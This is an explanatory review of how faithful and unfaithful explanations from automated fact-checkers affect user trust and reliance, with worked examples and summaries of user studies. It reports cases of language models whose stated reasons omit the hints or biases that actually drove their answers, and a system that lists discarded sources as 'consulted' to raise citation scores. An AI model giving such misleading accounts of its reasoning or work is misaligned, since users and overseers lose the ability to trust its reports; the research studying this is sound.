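# How Unfaithful Explanations Affect User Trust in Automated Fact-Checkers

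## What a faithful explanation is, and how trust in a fact-checker is measured

An automated fact-checker is a computer program that judges whether a claim, such as a sentence from a speech or a social media post, is true. It searches the web or a document collection for evidence, and a model compares the claim with that evidence. The model is now often a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. The fact-checker then gives a verdict, such as true, false or not enough evidence. It often also gives an explanation, which is a few sentences or highlighted passages offered as the reason for the verdict.

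Professional fact-checkers also give reasons, and their code of conduct requires them to name their sources fully enough for readers to repeat the check. An automated explanation can look much the same with far less to support it. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 works relevant to formal methods for fact-checking and point out that automated systems generally keep no checkable record of which document decided the verdict or what would have changed it. As a result, "the confident mistakes look exactly like the correct answers".

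In such an output, the verdict can be wrong or the explanation can misrepresent how the system reached it, and either can happen without the other.

### Faithful, plausible and sound explanations

A faithful explanation accurately reports what led the system to its verdict, while a plausible explanation is convincing to readers. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) drew this distinction for language models and argued that developers' training methods favour plausibility. They also argued that faithfulness is hard to measure, mainly because nobody has the true explanation to compare with the model's text.

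Researchers therefore test for faithfulness indirectly. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the experimenter inserts a new factor into the input and checks whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the factor. A faithful explanation mentions the factor if and only if the factor changed the decision. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set a somewhat stricter standard, under which each stated step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the stated steps, and no critical cause may be missing. The explanation must give the important causes and how they fit together, but it need not record the full computation.

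Soundness concerns the content of the explanation and leaves the process aside. An explanation is sound if its statements are true and do support the verdict, whatever produced the verdict. Kekatos and colleagues give a related property a formal definition: the evidence that the system used must entail the published justification. They found no general-purpose way of checking this across different fact-checkers. (Barez and colleagues use "sound" differently, for reasoning that meets standards such as logical correctness. They accept that a model may reason badly and report its bad reasoning faithfully.)

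A sound explanation can accompany a wrong verdict, because true statements may support a false conclusion when the search has missed the document that refutes it. A few systems, such as ProoFVer, are faithful by design. ProoFVer computes its verdict solely from a chain of small rewordings, each with a logical label, and shows the user that chain as the proof. Most fact-checkers built on language models have no such link between the explanation and the verdict.

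### One claim, four cases

Suppose a fact-checker is given an invented claim, "Norvale closed half of its public libraries between 2015 and 2020." The claim is false because the town had twelve libraries in 2015 and nine in 2020. The fact-checker retrieves the council's annual reports, which contain both figures, and a 2016 newspaper article about a plan to close six libraries. The council later dropped most of that plan.

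| Verdict | Explanation | What the user sees | What produced the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Faithful | "False. Council reports list twelve libraries in 2015 and nine in 2020, so a quarter closed." | The figures in the reports. With six libraries listed for 2020, the verdict would have been "true". |
| Right | Unfaithful | The same words | The phrase "closed half", which occurred mostly in false claims in the training data. The reports made no difference. |
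| Wrong | Faithful | "True. A 2016 article reports the closure of six of the town's twelve libraries." | The article, which the system misread as an account of closures that had happened. |
| Wrong | Unfaithful | The same words | The name of the politician who made the claim, whose earlier claims in the training data were mostly true. Without the article the verdict would have been the same. |

A user who reads the "false" verdict sees a sound explanation in either case and cannot tell whether the figures affected the verdict. A user who reads the "true" verdict can catch the error by opening the article and seeing that it describes a plan, whether or not the article influenced the verdict. On a single claim, then, the faithful and unfaithful explanations leave the user in the same position.

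A user who learns from the faithful explanation that the system confuses plans with events knows when to be careful with later claims. If they draw the same lesson from the unfaithful explanation, they will be watching for the wrong fault when the politician next says something untrue. The right verdict with the unfaithful explanation is similarly risky, because the next claim containing "closed half" may be true, and the system will call it false. Unfaithful explanations can also be cruder and cite figures that appear in no document.

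Reading a system's explanation closely is a poor substitute for experimenting on the system. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) studied language models' written solutions to maths problems. They restarted a model many times from each step and recorded how often it still reached its original answer. In one solution, a remark about a possible mistake raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to about 94%, while a similar remark left it unchanged. When other language models were asked to pick out the important steps from the text, the capable ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best attainable score. The study did not test human readers, who would have had only the same text to go on.

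Researchers usually grade fact-checkers' explanations on their visible content. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), one model returns the verdict and the explanation together, and two stronger models grade the explanation for its logic, its use of evidence and several kinds of bias. An explanation could get full marks on all of these without having affected the verdict.

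### Why a language model's explanation may be unfaithful

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, gives the simplest reason to doubt a model's explanations. A model asked to explain its answer generates the explanation by the same process that generated the answer, and it has no record of that process to consult. The argument is weaker when the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, since the verdict may then depend on that reasoning. Du and colleagues found steps that clearly changed the outcome, so the question is how often the written reasons determine the verdict.

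Barez and colleagues collect evidence that language models' explanations are often unfaithful. A common experiment plants a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer, and checks whether the model's explanation mentions the hint in cases where it changed the model's answer. In the tests they review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues note other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

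The figure also depends on whether one checks a model's preliminary "thinking" or its final answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports similar tests on 12 models with downloadable weights. A keyword search, which gives only approximate rates, found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking texts but only about 28.6% of their final answers. A user who sees only the final answer would therefore miss most of the acknowledgments.

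None of those tests used fact-checkers, but two studies suggest that a fact-checker's verdict may not always depend on the evidence it cites either. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) first asked seven language models for verdicts without any evidence. They then supplied accurate evidence on claims for which a model had given the same wrong verdict in every run. The models corrected themselves in only about 25% to 44% of these cases on claims from established fact-checking collections, and in 24% to 95% on claims about recent events outside their training data. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) changed the prompts that steer a fact-checker's search. About half of the retrieved evidence was unique to each version, yet the verdicts stayed largely stable. This is weaker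 evidence, since different documents can support the same conclusion. Neither study examined explanations, but an explanation that credits the retrieved documents would be unfaithful wherever the model's prior leaning had determined the verdict.

Sometimes the explanation cannot be the source of the verdict. Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, describe a system that writes full fact-checking articles. Its input includes a professional fact-checker's verdict, so the language model writes towards a known conclusion. The software also adds a sentence beginning "The following sources were consulted but could not be accessed", which lists documents that an earlier filter had discarded as empty or irrelevant. Truong and Tian acknowledge that the sentence is there to raise the automatic citation scores and reflects no real engagement with those sources, but a reader would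 take it for an account of the research.

### Trust and reliance

Whether an explanation is faithful is a fact about the system, so the explanation's effect on people must be measured separately. Researchers distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person adopts the system's verdict.

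People's trust in a system can differ from how much they rely on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and argue that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the advice when they should. People may express high trust in a system that happens to agree with them, or distrust a system but follow it because they have no alternative. If an explanation raises trust ratings for a fact-checker, it is still unclear whether users accept more of its verdicts, and whether the additional verdicts they accept are right.

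Over-reliance means accepting a wrong verdict, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Calibrated reliance, which much of the literature calls appropriate reliance, means accepting right verdicts and rejecting wrong ones. The acceptance gap measures this as *a* − *b*, where *a* is the share of right verdicts that users accept and *b* is the share of wrong verdicts that they accept. The gap is 1 for users who accept every right verdict and no wrong one, and 0 for users who accept right and wrong verdicts equally often.

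### Why accuracy can rise without better judgment

Many experiments report a different number, the share of claims on which the user ends up with the correct answer. Raees and Papangelis found it in 16 of their 22 studies. It depends on *a* and *b*, but also on *p*, the share of the system's verdicts that are right:

user accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *b*)

The first term covers right verdicts that the user accepts, and the second covers wrong verdicts that the user rejects. (The formula assumes a choice between two answers, so that rejecting a wrong verdict leaves the user with the right one. With a third option such as "not enough evidence", a user can reject a wrong verdict and still be mistaken.)

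Suppose the fact-checker is right on 80% of claims. Without explanations, users accept 70% of its right verdicts and 50% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy, counting both right verdicts accepted and wrong ones rejected, is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66. The designers then add explanations that make every verdict more persuasive, and both acceptance rates rise by 15 points. Accuracy becomes 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.75. It rises by nine points because users accept more verdicts and the system is usually right, but the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong verdicts stays at 0.20.

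| Users | *a* | *b* | Gap | Accuracy at *p* = 0.8 | Accuracy at *p* = 0.5 | Accuracy at *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| More accepting | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Better at telling right from wrong | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Accept everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

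At *p* = 0.8, users who have become more accepting and users whose judgment has improved get nearly the same accuracy score, and users who accept blindly score higher than both. Raising *a* and *b* by the same amount *d* changes accuracy by (2*p* − 1)·*d*, so accuracy rises if the system is right more than half the time and falls if it is right less often. When *p* is one half, the change is zero and accuracy depends only on the gap *a* − *b*. Whether explanations appear to help therefore depends partly on the mix of right and wrong verdicts the experimenter chooses.

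Explanations can increase acceptance of both correct and incorrect recommendations. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports preliminary results from an experiment in which some recommendations came with a predicted outcome as their explanation. Participants tended to follow more correct recommendations when they came with this explanation (83.8%) and to override fewer incorrect ones (29.1%). The effects offset each other, leaving accuracy unchanged, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed both.

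The acceptance gap also has a weakness, because users can agree with a verdict without relying on it. Suppose a user ignores the fact-checker and judges 70% of true-or-false claims correctly, whether its verdict is right or wrong. That user will agree with 70% of the right verdicts and 30% of the wrong ones, which gives a gap of 0.40 with no reliance. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only over cases where the human and AI recommendations differ. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) follows that approach when it calculates how often people accept correct and incorrect advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise counts over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer and abandons it for the system's wrong one.

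These stricter measures normally require participants to commit to an answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. But someone who looks up a claim in a fact-checker may well have no answer yet. Another way to control for prior knowledge is to include a verdict-only condition, a group that sees the same verdicts with no explanation. If the experimenter assigns people to groups at random, prior knowledge should be about equal in both, so a difference in *a* or *b* can be attributed to the explanation.

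### A wrong verdict is not an unfaithful explanation

Both *a* and *b* are defined by whether the verdict is right, so an experimenter can measure them without knowing whether any explanation was faithful. Most experiments on fact-checkers do this. In the library example, they compare the "false" verdict with the "true" one. If explanations raise *b*, people are over-relying on wrong verdicts, but every explanation may have been faithful. A system that misreads a plan as a closure can mislead people even if it accurately reports that it relied on the article.

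To measure the effect of unfaithfulness, an experimenter has to keep the verdict fixed and vary whether the explanation gives the verdict's real cause. Few have tried, and the example shows part of the difficulty. If the faithful and unfaithful explanations are worded identically, users who see a single output have no basis for responding differently. Their responses can differ only if they learn from another source how the explanations were produced, see enough verdicts to notice that the stated reasons do not predict the next one, or read explanations that are worded differently. But explanations that differ in faithfulness will often also differ in plausibility and soundness.

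## Why an explanation could raise trust without improving judgment

An explanation can change how people respond to a verdict in several ways, each with a different effect on *a* and *b*, the shares of right and wrong verdicts that users accept. Some of these ways raise both shares, so users rely on the fact-checker more but are no better at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

### Explanations as signals

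A user who cannot check a claim can still treat the explanation as a clue to whether the verdict is right. The clue is useful only if convincing explanations accompany right verdicts more often than wrong ones.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a fact-checker is right 80% of the time, so a user is 80% confident in its verdicts. The user finds the explanation convincing for 90% of the right verdicts and 90% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 verdicts, 720 right ones and 180 wrong ones then come with a convincing explanation. Of these 900 verdicts, 80% are right, the same share as before, so a convincing explanation should not change the user's confidence.

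Now suppose that faithful explanations would leave the first figure at 90% but cut the second to 45%, because an accurate account of a mistake often sounds like one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the confidence that each kind of explanation justifies:

P(right | convincing) = (0.8 × 0.90) / (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.45) = 0.72 / 0.81 ≈ 0.89

P(right | unconvincing) = (0.8 × 0.10) / (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.55) = 0.08 / 0.19 ≈ 0.42

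The user should now accept verdicts with a convincing explanation and reject the rest. Compared with accepting everything, this raises the acceptance gap from 0 to 0.45. Accuracy rises only from 80% to 83%, because the user rejects 80 right verdicts along with 110 wrong ones. A weaker effect would not change any decisions. If faithfulness cut the share of wrong verdicts with convincing explanations only to 60%, unconvincing explanations would come with 80 right verdicts and 80 wrong ones, and the user would do just as well to accept them all.

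On this argument, explanations improve judgment only if people find explanations of wrong verdicts less convincing than explanations of correct ones. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) applied much the same test to brain scans, using 16 methods of producing heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model. A heatmap's plausibility to doctors did not reliably indicate whether the model had graded a tumour correctly for any of the methods, though only six neurosurgeons took part. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that some kinds of explanation pushed users towards accepting a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. Training may make this worse. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found signs that training models on human preferences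 makes errors harder to spot from the justification.

The calculation also assumes that users know how often convincing explanations accompany wrong verdicts, which they could learn only by finding out afterwards which verdicts were right. In the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance on an adviser only when the experimenters told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong on every earlier trial was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Most people who look up a claim never get such feedback, so even an informative signal might not help them much.

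There is also a limit to what an explanation can add. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal user who draws every possible inference from the available information. Let R stand for the best performance such a user can expect. They prove that

R(input, prediction, explanation) = R(input, prediction)

because the explanation is itself computed from the input and the prediction and so cannot contain anything further about the answer. For a fact-checker, the ideal user would have read all the evidence that the system read. (The proof does not quite fit language models, which can bring in facts from their training that appear nowhere in the evidence.) Real users have seldom read the evidence, and they miss things when they do. If explanations help, it is mostly by making up for that.

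### Explanations that make a verdict easier to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In its main example, a system reports that a maze has a path to the exit. Without an explanation, the user must either solve the maze or trust the system. If the system draws the path, the user can trace it in seconds and see whether it runs through a wall. Checking the path is much quicker than finding it, so the user can catch errors even when the system is less accurate than they are.

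Most explanations in the research literature describe the model's process and leave the user to judge the answer. A typical one highlights the words that most influenced the model. In Fok and Weld's example, a model wrongly classes a film review as positive. The highlighted words are positive, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. By contrast, if the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying he was born in Ulm settles it.

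Fok and Weld tabulate 29 tasks from earlier experiments to find those in which people using the system did better than either people or the system alone. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five of the tasks, and people using the system did better in all five. They also did better in three other tasks, but in those, people did as well when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations counted as verifiable.

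If the argument is right, *b* should fall where an explanation makes checking quicker, and stay the same or rise where it does not. Fact-checking falls between the maze and the film review, because a quotation with a link is quick to check but may not settle the claim. Fok and Weld consider a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. They expect that showing the user a path to one exit would not help much, because the user also needs the paths to the other two. In the same way, a passage that supports a verdict does not rule out a better source that contradicts it. If the passage turns out not to support the verdict, the user knows that the explanation has failed but not whether the claim is true.

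Guo and colleagues think the verifiability argument is too narrow. Information can help people decide without bearing directly on the answer, for example by warning them that the model is unreliable and that they should fall back on what they know. A notice that a fact-checker often errs on local politics would not help readers verify a verdict, but those who know the town could rely on their own knowledge instead. This seems right, and it matters for faithfulness because a faithful explanation could also warn readers that the model is unreliable.

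Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by whether the verdict was right, as the acceptance gap does. A user with no other evidence should accept every verdict from a fact-checker that is right 80% of the time, including those that turn out to be wrong. That user's gap will be zero even though they reasoned well. A small gap therefore shows that users did not distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, but not that they were careless.

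### When checking is worth the effort

People may not check a verdict even when checking is easy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of doing a task themselves, or of checking the system's answer, against the risk of accepting it. On this view, an explanation should reduce over-reliance when it saves a lot of effort, and so should larger rewards for accuracy. An explanation that takes about as much work to read as the task takes to do should make no difference.

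The study tested this with four-exit mazes and a simulated AI that picked the correct exit 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its highlighted path went through a wall.

- In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in the largest ones, where solving the maze unaided took the most effort.
- Written directions ("left, up, right") led to more over-reliance than the highlighted path. They were no better than having no explanation.
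- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.
- A bonus of 50 cents for each correct maze led to less over-reliance than a bonus of one cent.

These results are good evidence that over-reliance responds to effort and reward. They are weaker evidence about fact-checking, because every wrong answer in the mazes came with a visible error. When a written explanation misreports a newspaper article, the reader must open the article to find the mistake, so checking the explanation is more like checking the written directions than the highlighted path.

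There is a further complication for persuasive explanations. Suppose that catching a wrong verdict is worth ten minutes of a user's time, that checking catches 90% of errors, and that the user thinks 20% of verdicts are wrong. A check is then worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 minutes. If it takes two minutes, the user will skip it, and if a link to the right page cuts it to 30 seconds, the user should do it. But if the explanation is so persuasive that the user now thinks there is only a 3% chance of error, the check is worth about 16 seconds and the user will skip it again. An explanation can thus make checking easier and still lead to less of it. (These figures are also invented.)

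It can also be rational to give up on understanding. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models explanation as a search for a concept that both parties share and that connects to what is being explained. In the simplest version, an explainer with 100 concepts needs about 20 attempts on average if the listener shares four of them, and about four attempts if the listener shares 24. Each failure also lowers the estimate of how much the two have in common, so at some point it makes sense to stop and decide whether to trust the explainer. Truong and colleagues worry that language models will gain this trust with compelling but spurious explanations. Their model does not show this, since it assumes an honest explainer, but it does show why users might settle for less than a full explanation.

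### Reasons as a shortcut

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, doubt that people weigh each explanation. They draw on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, habitual thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Evaluating every explanation is tiring, so people form a general impression of how competent the system is and act on that. They can then mistake fluent prose, a precise figure or the mere presence of reasons for quality, and even reasons with no content may have some effect. If so, explanations should raise *a* and *b* together whatever they contain, and *b* should fall if something makes people stop and think.

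Buçinca and colleagues tested the last part with 199 participants, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button. When the AI was wrong, people who saw everything immediately followed it to the wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who were slowed down. Slowing people down raised the share who found the right ingredient on these questions from 8% to 27%, but people without any AI found it 49% of the time. Participants also tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

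Every participant who had the AI's help also received its explanations, so the experiment cannot show that the explanations caused the over-reliance. Two other papers give more direct evidence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased adherence to correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people corrected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that written explanations seemed to be the most convincing kind for people with no experience of AI, whether or not the AI was right, though this comparison was descriptive and not statistically tested.

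The shortcut account and the cost-benefit account are hard to separate, because people who are saving effort would be expected to take shortcuts. Vasconcelos and colleagues reinterpret the forced delays as a change in costs. But their maze results count against a strong version of the shortcut account, since participants used an easy explanation without being forced to slow down.

### Would a faithful explanation help?

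None of these arguments requires an explanation to be faithful. Many researchers still expect faithfulness to prevent misplaced trust, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an imaginary model that predicts epilepsy. Its explanation cites white blood cell counts and serotonin levels, so the doctor accepts the prediction. The model actually relied on the number of days since the patient's last appointment, and the doctor would have looked at the prediction again if they had known this.

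Real models produce explanations with this kind of gap. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) compares the concepts that a model's explanation implies influenced its answer with the concepts that actually did. It estimates the actual influence by changing one concept at a time in the question. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias, and some explanations of medical answers misstated which evidence had affected the answer. Many readers would object to the true causes if they knew them.

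But the epilepsy example works because the true cause is obviously a bad reason. Many fact-checking errors have causes that look reasonable. In the library example, the system mistook a plan for actual closures, and anyone who had not seen the article would have found its faithful explanation as convincing as a correct report.

An unfaithful explanation can also be useful. The council's figures, for instance, let a user confirm that the library claim is false even if the figures did not influence the verdict. Fok and Weld compare this to a person who answers by intuition and then works out a justification. Others can check the justification even though it does not describe how the person reached the answer. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision.

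Guo and colleagues go further and call faithfulness neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding. Their reanalysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews offers suggestive evidence. Highlighting the words that a standard method identified as important to the model raised participants' accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. The gap between the two was well within the margin of error. However, accuracy can rise just because people accept the model's answers more often, so this does not show that random highlights improved anyone's judgment.

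### When faithfulness should improve calibration

In the Bayesian example, faithfulness was assumed to cut the share of wrong verdicts with convincing explanations from 90% to 45%. This could happen if half of the 200 wrong verdicts came from misread passages and half from irrelevant cues, such as the name of the politician who made the claim. Faithful explanations of the misreadings would be as convincing as before, while those that revealed the irrelevant cues would convince nobody.

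Irrelevant cues can also lead to right verdicts, however. Suppose that they account for a quarter of the 800 right verdicts. Faithful explanations would make those unconvincing too, and the benefit would shrink:

| Explanations | Convincing when right | Convincing when wrong | Justified confidence if convincing | Justified confidence if unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally convincing for right and wrong verdicts | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
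| Faithful, with irrelevant cues behind half the wrong verdicts | 90% | 45% | 89% | 42% |
| Faithful, with irrelevant cues also behind a quarter of the right verdicts | 67.5% | 45% | 86% | 70% |

In the last row, 30% of verdicts with unconvincing explanations are wrong, compared with 14% of the others. Most verdicts with unconvincing explanations are still right, so a user who rejects them all will lose accuracy. The explanations help only users who are prepared to check, by showing them where errors are more common.

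So faithfulness should improve calibration on a single claim if:

- wrong verdicts come from irrelevant or weak causes more often than right verdicts do;
- an unfaithful explanation would have hidden those causes behind better-sounding ones;
- the reader can recognise a bad reason, either from general knowledge or because the evidence is at hand;
- the stakes justify the effort of reading the explanation and, where it looks doubtful, checking the claim.

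Fok and Weld acknowledge that faithfulness could also help users learn how a system tends to behave over many claims. This can happen only if the system's faults recur and users find out often enough when a verdict was wrong.

Fact-checkers built on language models may meet some of these conditions. Sun and colleagues found that these models often keep a wrong verdict even when given accurate evidence. In those cases, a faithful explanation would have to state that the documents made little or no difference, which readers could recognize as a problem without any expertise. The same statement would have to accompany every right verdict that the model had reached before seeing the documents, so it would help users tell right verdicts from wrong ones only if the model is less accurate when it disregards the evidence.

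## Experiments that give the same verdict with and without an explanation

Measuring an explanation's effect on *a* and *b*, the shares of right and wrong verdicts that people accept, requires both a verdict-only condition and some wrong verdicts. Few experiments on fact-checkers include both. The experiment that comes closest used a chatbot that answered factual questions, a task much like judging a claim.

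### Right and wrong answers to hard questions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system, before giving their own. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. In each set of four, one answer appeared alone, one with a paragraph of explanation, one with links to three sources, and one with both. The experimenters assigned questions to these conditions at random and never told participants which answers were right. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

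The agreement rates below come from the experiment, and the other columns are calculated from them. The last column assumes that people would agree just as often with a system that was right 80% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when right (*a*) | Agreed when wrong (*b*) | Gap | Accuracy at *p* = 0.5 (as tested) | Accuracy at *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 | 44.5% | 58.1% |
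| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.05 | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.03 | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Without sources, explanations raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by about 5 points when it was wrong. With sources, the increases were 6.5 and 8.7 points. On average, explanations added about 9 points for right answers and 7 for wrong ones, a nearly uniform rise in acceptance. Kim and colleagues note that a smaller fact-checking experiment by Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) also found more reliance on wrong answers when a language model explained them.

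Theta's answer had a larger effect than its explanation. Theta was right half the time, so people who ignored it would have agreed with it about half the time, however much they knew. Participants agreed with 72.7% of its answers when they saw only the answer, and with 80.5% when they also saw an explanation.

The negative gaps in the first two rows mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the experimenters chose questions that people tend to get wrong. They took 32 questions from children's books of surprising facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly, so most of the true answers sounded false. With more ordinary questions, the gaps would probably be positive, and explanations might have a different effect.

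### Whether the explanations improved judgment

Explanations moved the gap from −0.11 to −0.05, even though over-reliance rose, but the statistics do not establish that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues report that sources changed agreement significantly more for right answers than for wrong ones (p = 0.002), but they report no such difference for explanations. A rough calculation from the percentages, treating all responses as independent, puts the improvement from explanations between −0.03 and 0.16 with 95% confidence. When sources were already present, adding an explanation lowered the gap slightly.

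Explanations raised participants' accuracy when Theta was right and lowered it when Theta was wrong, and the difference between these effects was highly significant. This is good evidence that participants relied on Theta more when they saw explanations. It is no evidence that they could tell when to rely on it, because agreeing more often with both right and wrong answers would produce the same result.

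Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each response justified its answer. Among responses without sources, answers with an explanation averaged 5.52 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong, while answers without one averaged 2.58 and 2.81. The ratings of these explained answers therefore didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Explanations made people more confident in their final answers, whether Theta was right or wrong. They also reduced the share of cases in which people wanted to ask a follow-up question from 68% to 28%.

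Sources did much more than explanations to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But with a system that was usually right, explanations alone would still give slightly higher accuracy than sources alone (see the last column of the table).

### Contradictions in the explanation

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One listed skin as having more water than the lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Readers could tell that these explanations were unsound without any outside knowledge. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so a contradiction always meant that Theta was wrong.

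People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The difference is significant (p = 0.002), but the contradictions occurred naturally on three questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

Many people accepted the answer despite the contradiction. Agreement with explained wrong answers was about 80%, but it would have been about 62% if everyone had rejected the self-contradicting responses. Agreement with wrong answers that had no explanation was about 73%, so people agreed roughly as often when the explanation contradicted itself as when there was none. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, which might help readers who would otherwise skim past them.

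### Links that most people did not open

Adding sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. No other addition clearly widened the gap between the two. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify. The links in the experiment were real and relevant, and the linked pages were mostly accurate.

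189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When links were available, people opened at least one in about 26% of cases. On the questions that Theta got wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not and 19.5% when there were no links. Most of those who opened a link still ended up with Theta's wrong answer. People chose whether to open links, so those who did may have been more careful in the first place.

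People opened links somewhat less often when there was also an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). A persuasive explanation could cause such a drop by making checking seem less worthwhile.

In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. These participants checked sources far more often than those in the online experiment, in about 64% of cases. Participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. People may be more careful when they know a researcher is watching, so the lower rate from the online experiment is probably the better guide to ordinary behaviour.

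Links could also mislead. Several participants in the online experiment wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and confidence rose with sources even when Theta was wrong. Since most people did not open the links, irrelevant ones might have reassured them as much. The experiment did not test this, as it had no condition with bad links.

### Perceived usefulness and performance

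*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of verdicts on whole news articles with 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. Everyone judged eight articles about the environment, crime and gender, first unaided and then with a truthfulness score from a simulated AI system. One group saw only the score, a second also saw highlighted passages and a readability rating, and a third saw the score with a short written explanation. The experimenters deliberately gave the wrong score to two of the eight articles, one true and one fake.

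*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) appears to report the same experiment again, since the recruitment figures and several test statistics are identical. The two papers are best counted as one piece of evidence.

Crowdworkers who saw either kind of explanation trusted the system more than those who saw only the score, and they found the information more useful and easier to understand. When asked in an open question what else they would like to see, 20% of the score-only group requested an explanation of how the system worked, compared with 10% and 8% of the two groups that saw explanations.

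It is less clear that explanations made anyone more accurate. Crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82% once they had seen the system's score, which was better than the system's own 75%. They could have improved this much without judging when to trust the score. If they had started out equally accurate on every article, and had then agreed with the system 18 percentage points more often whether it was right or wrong, they would also have reached 82%. The journalists were right 88% of the time unaided and 89% with the system.

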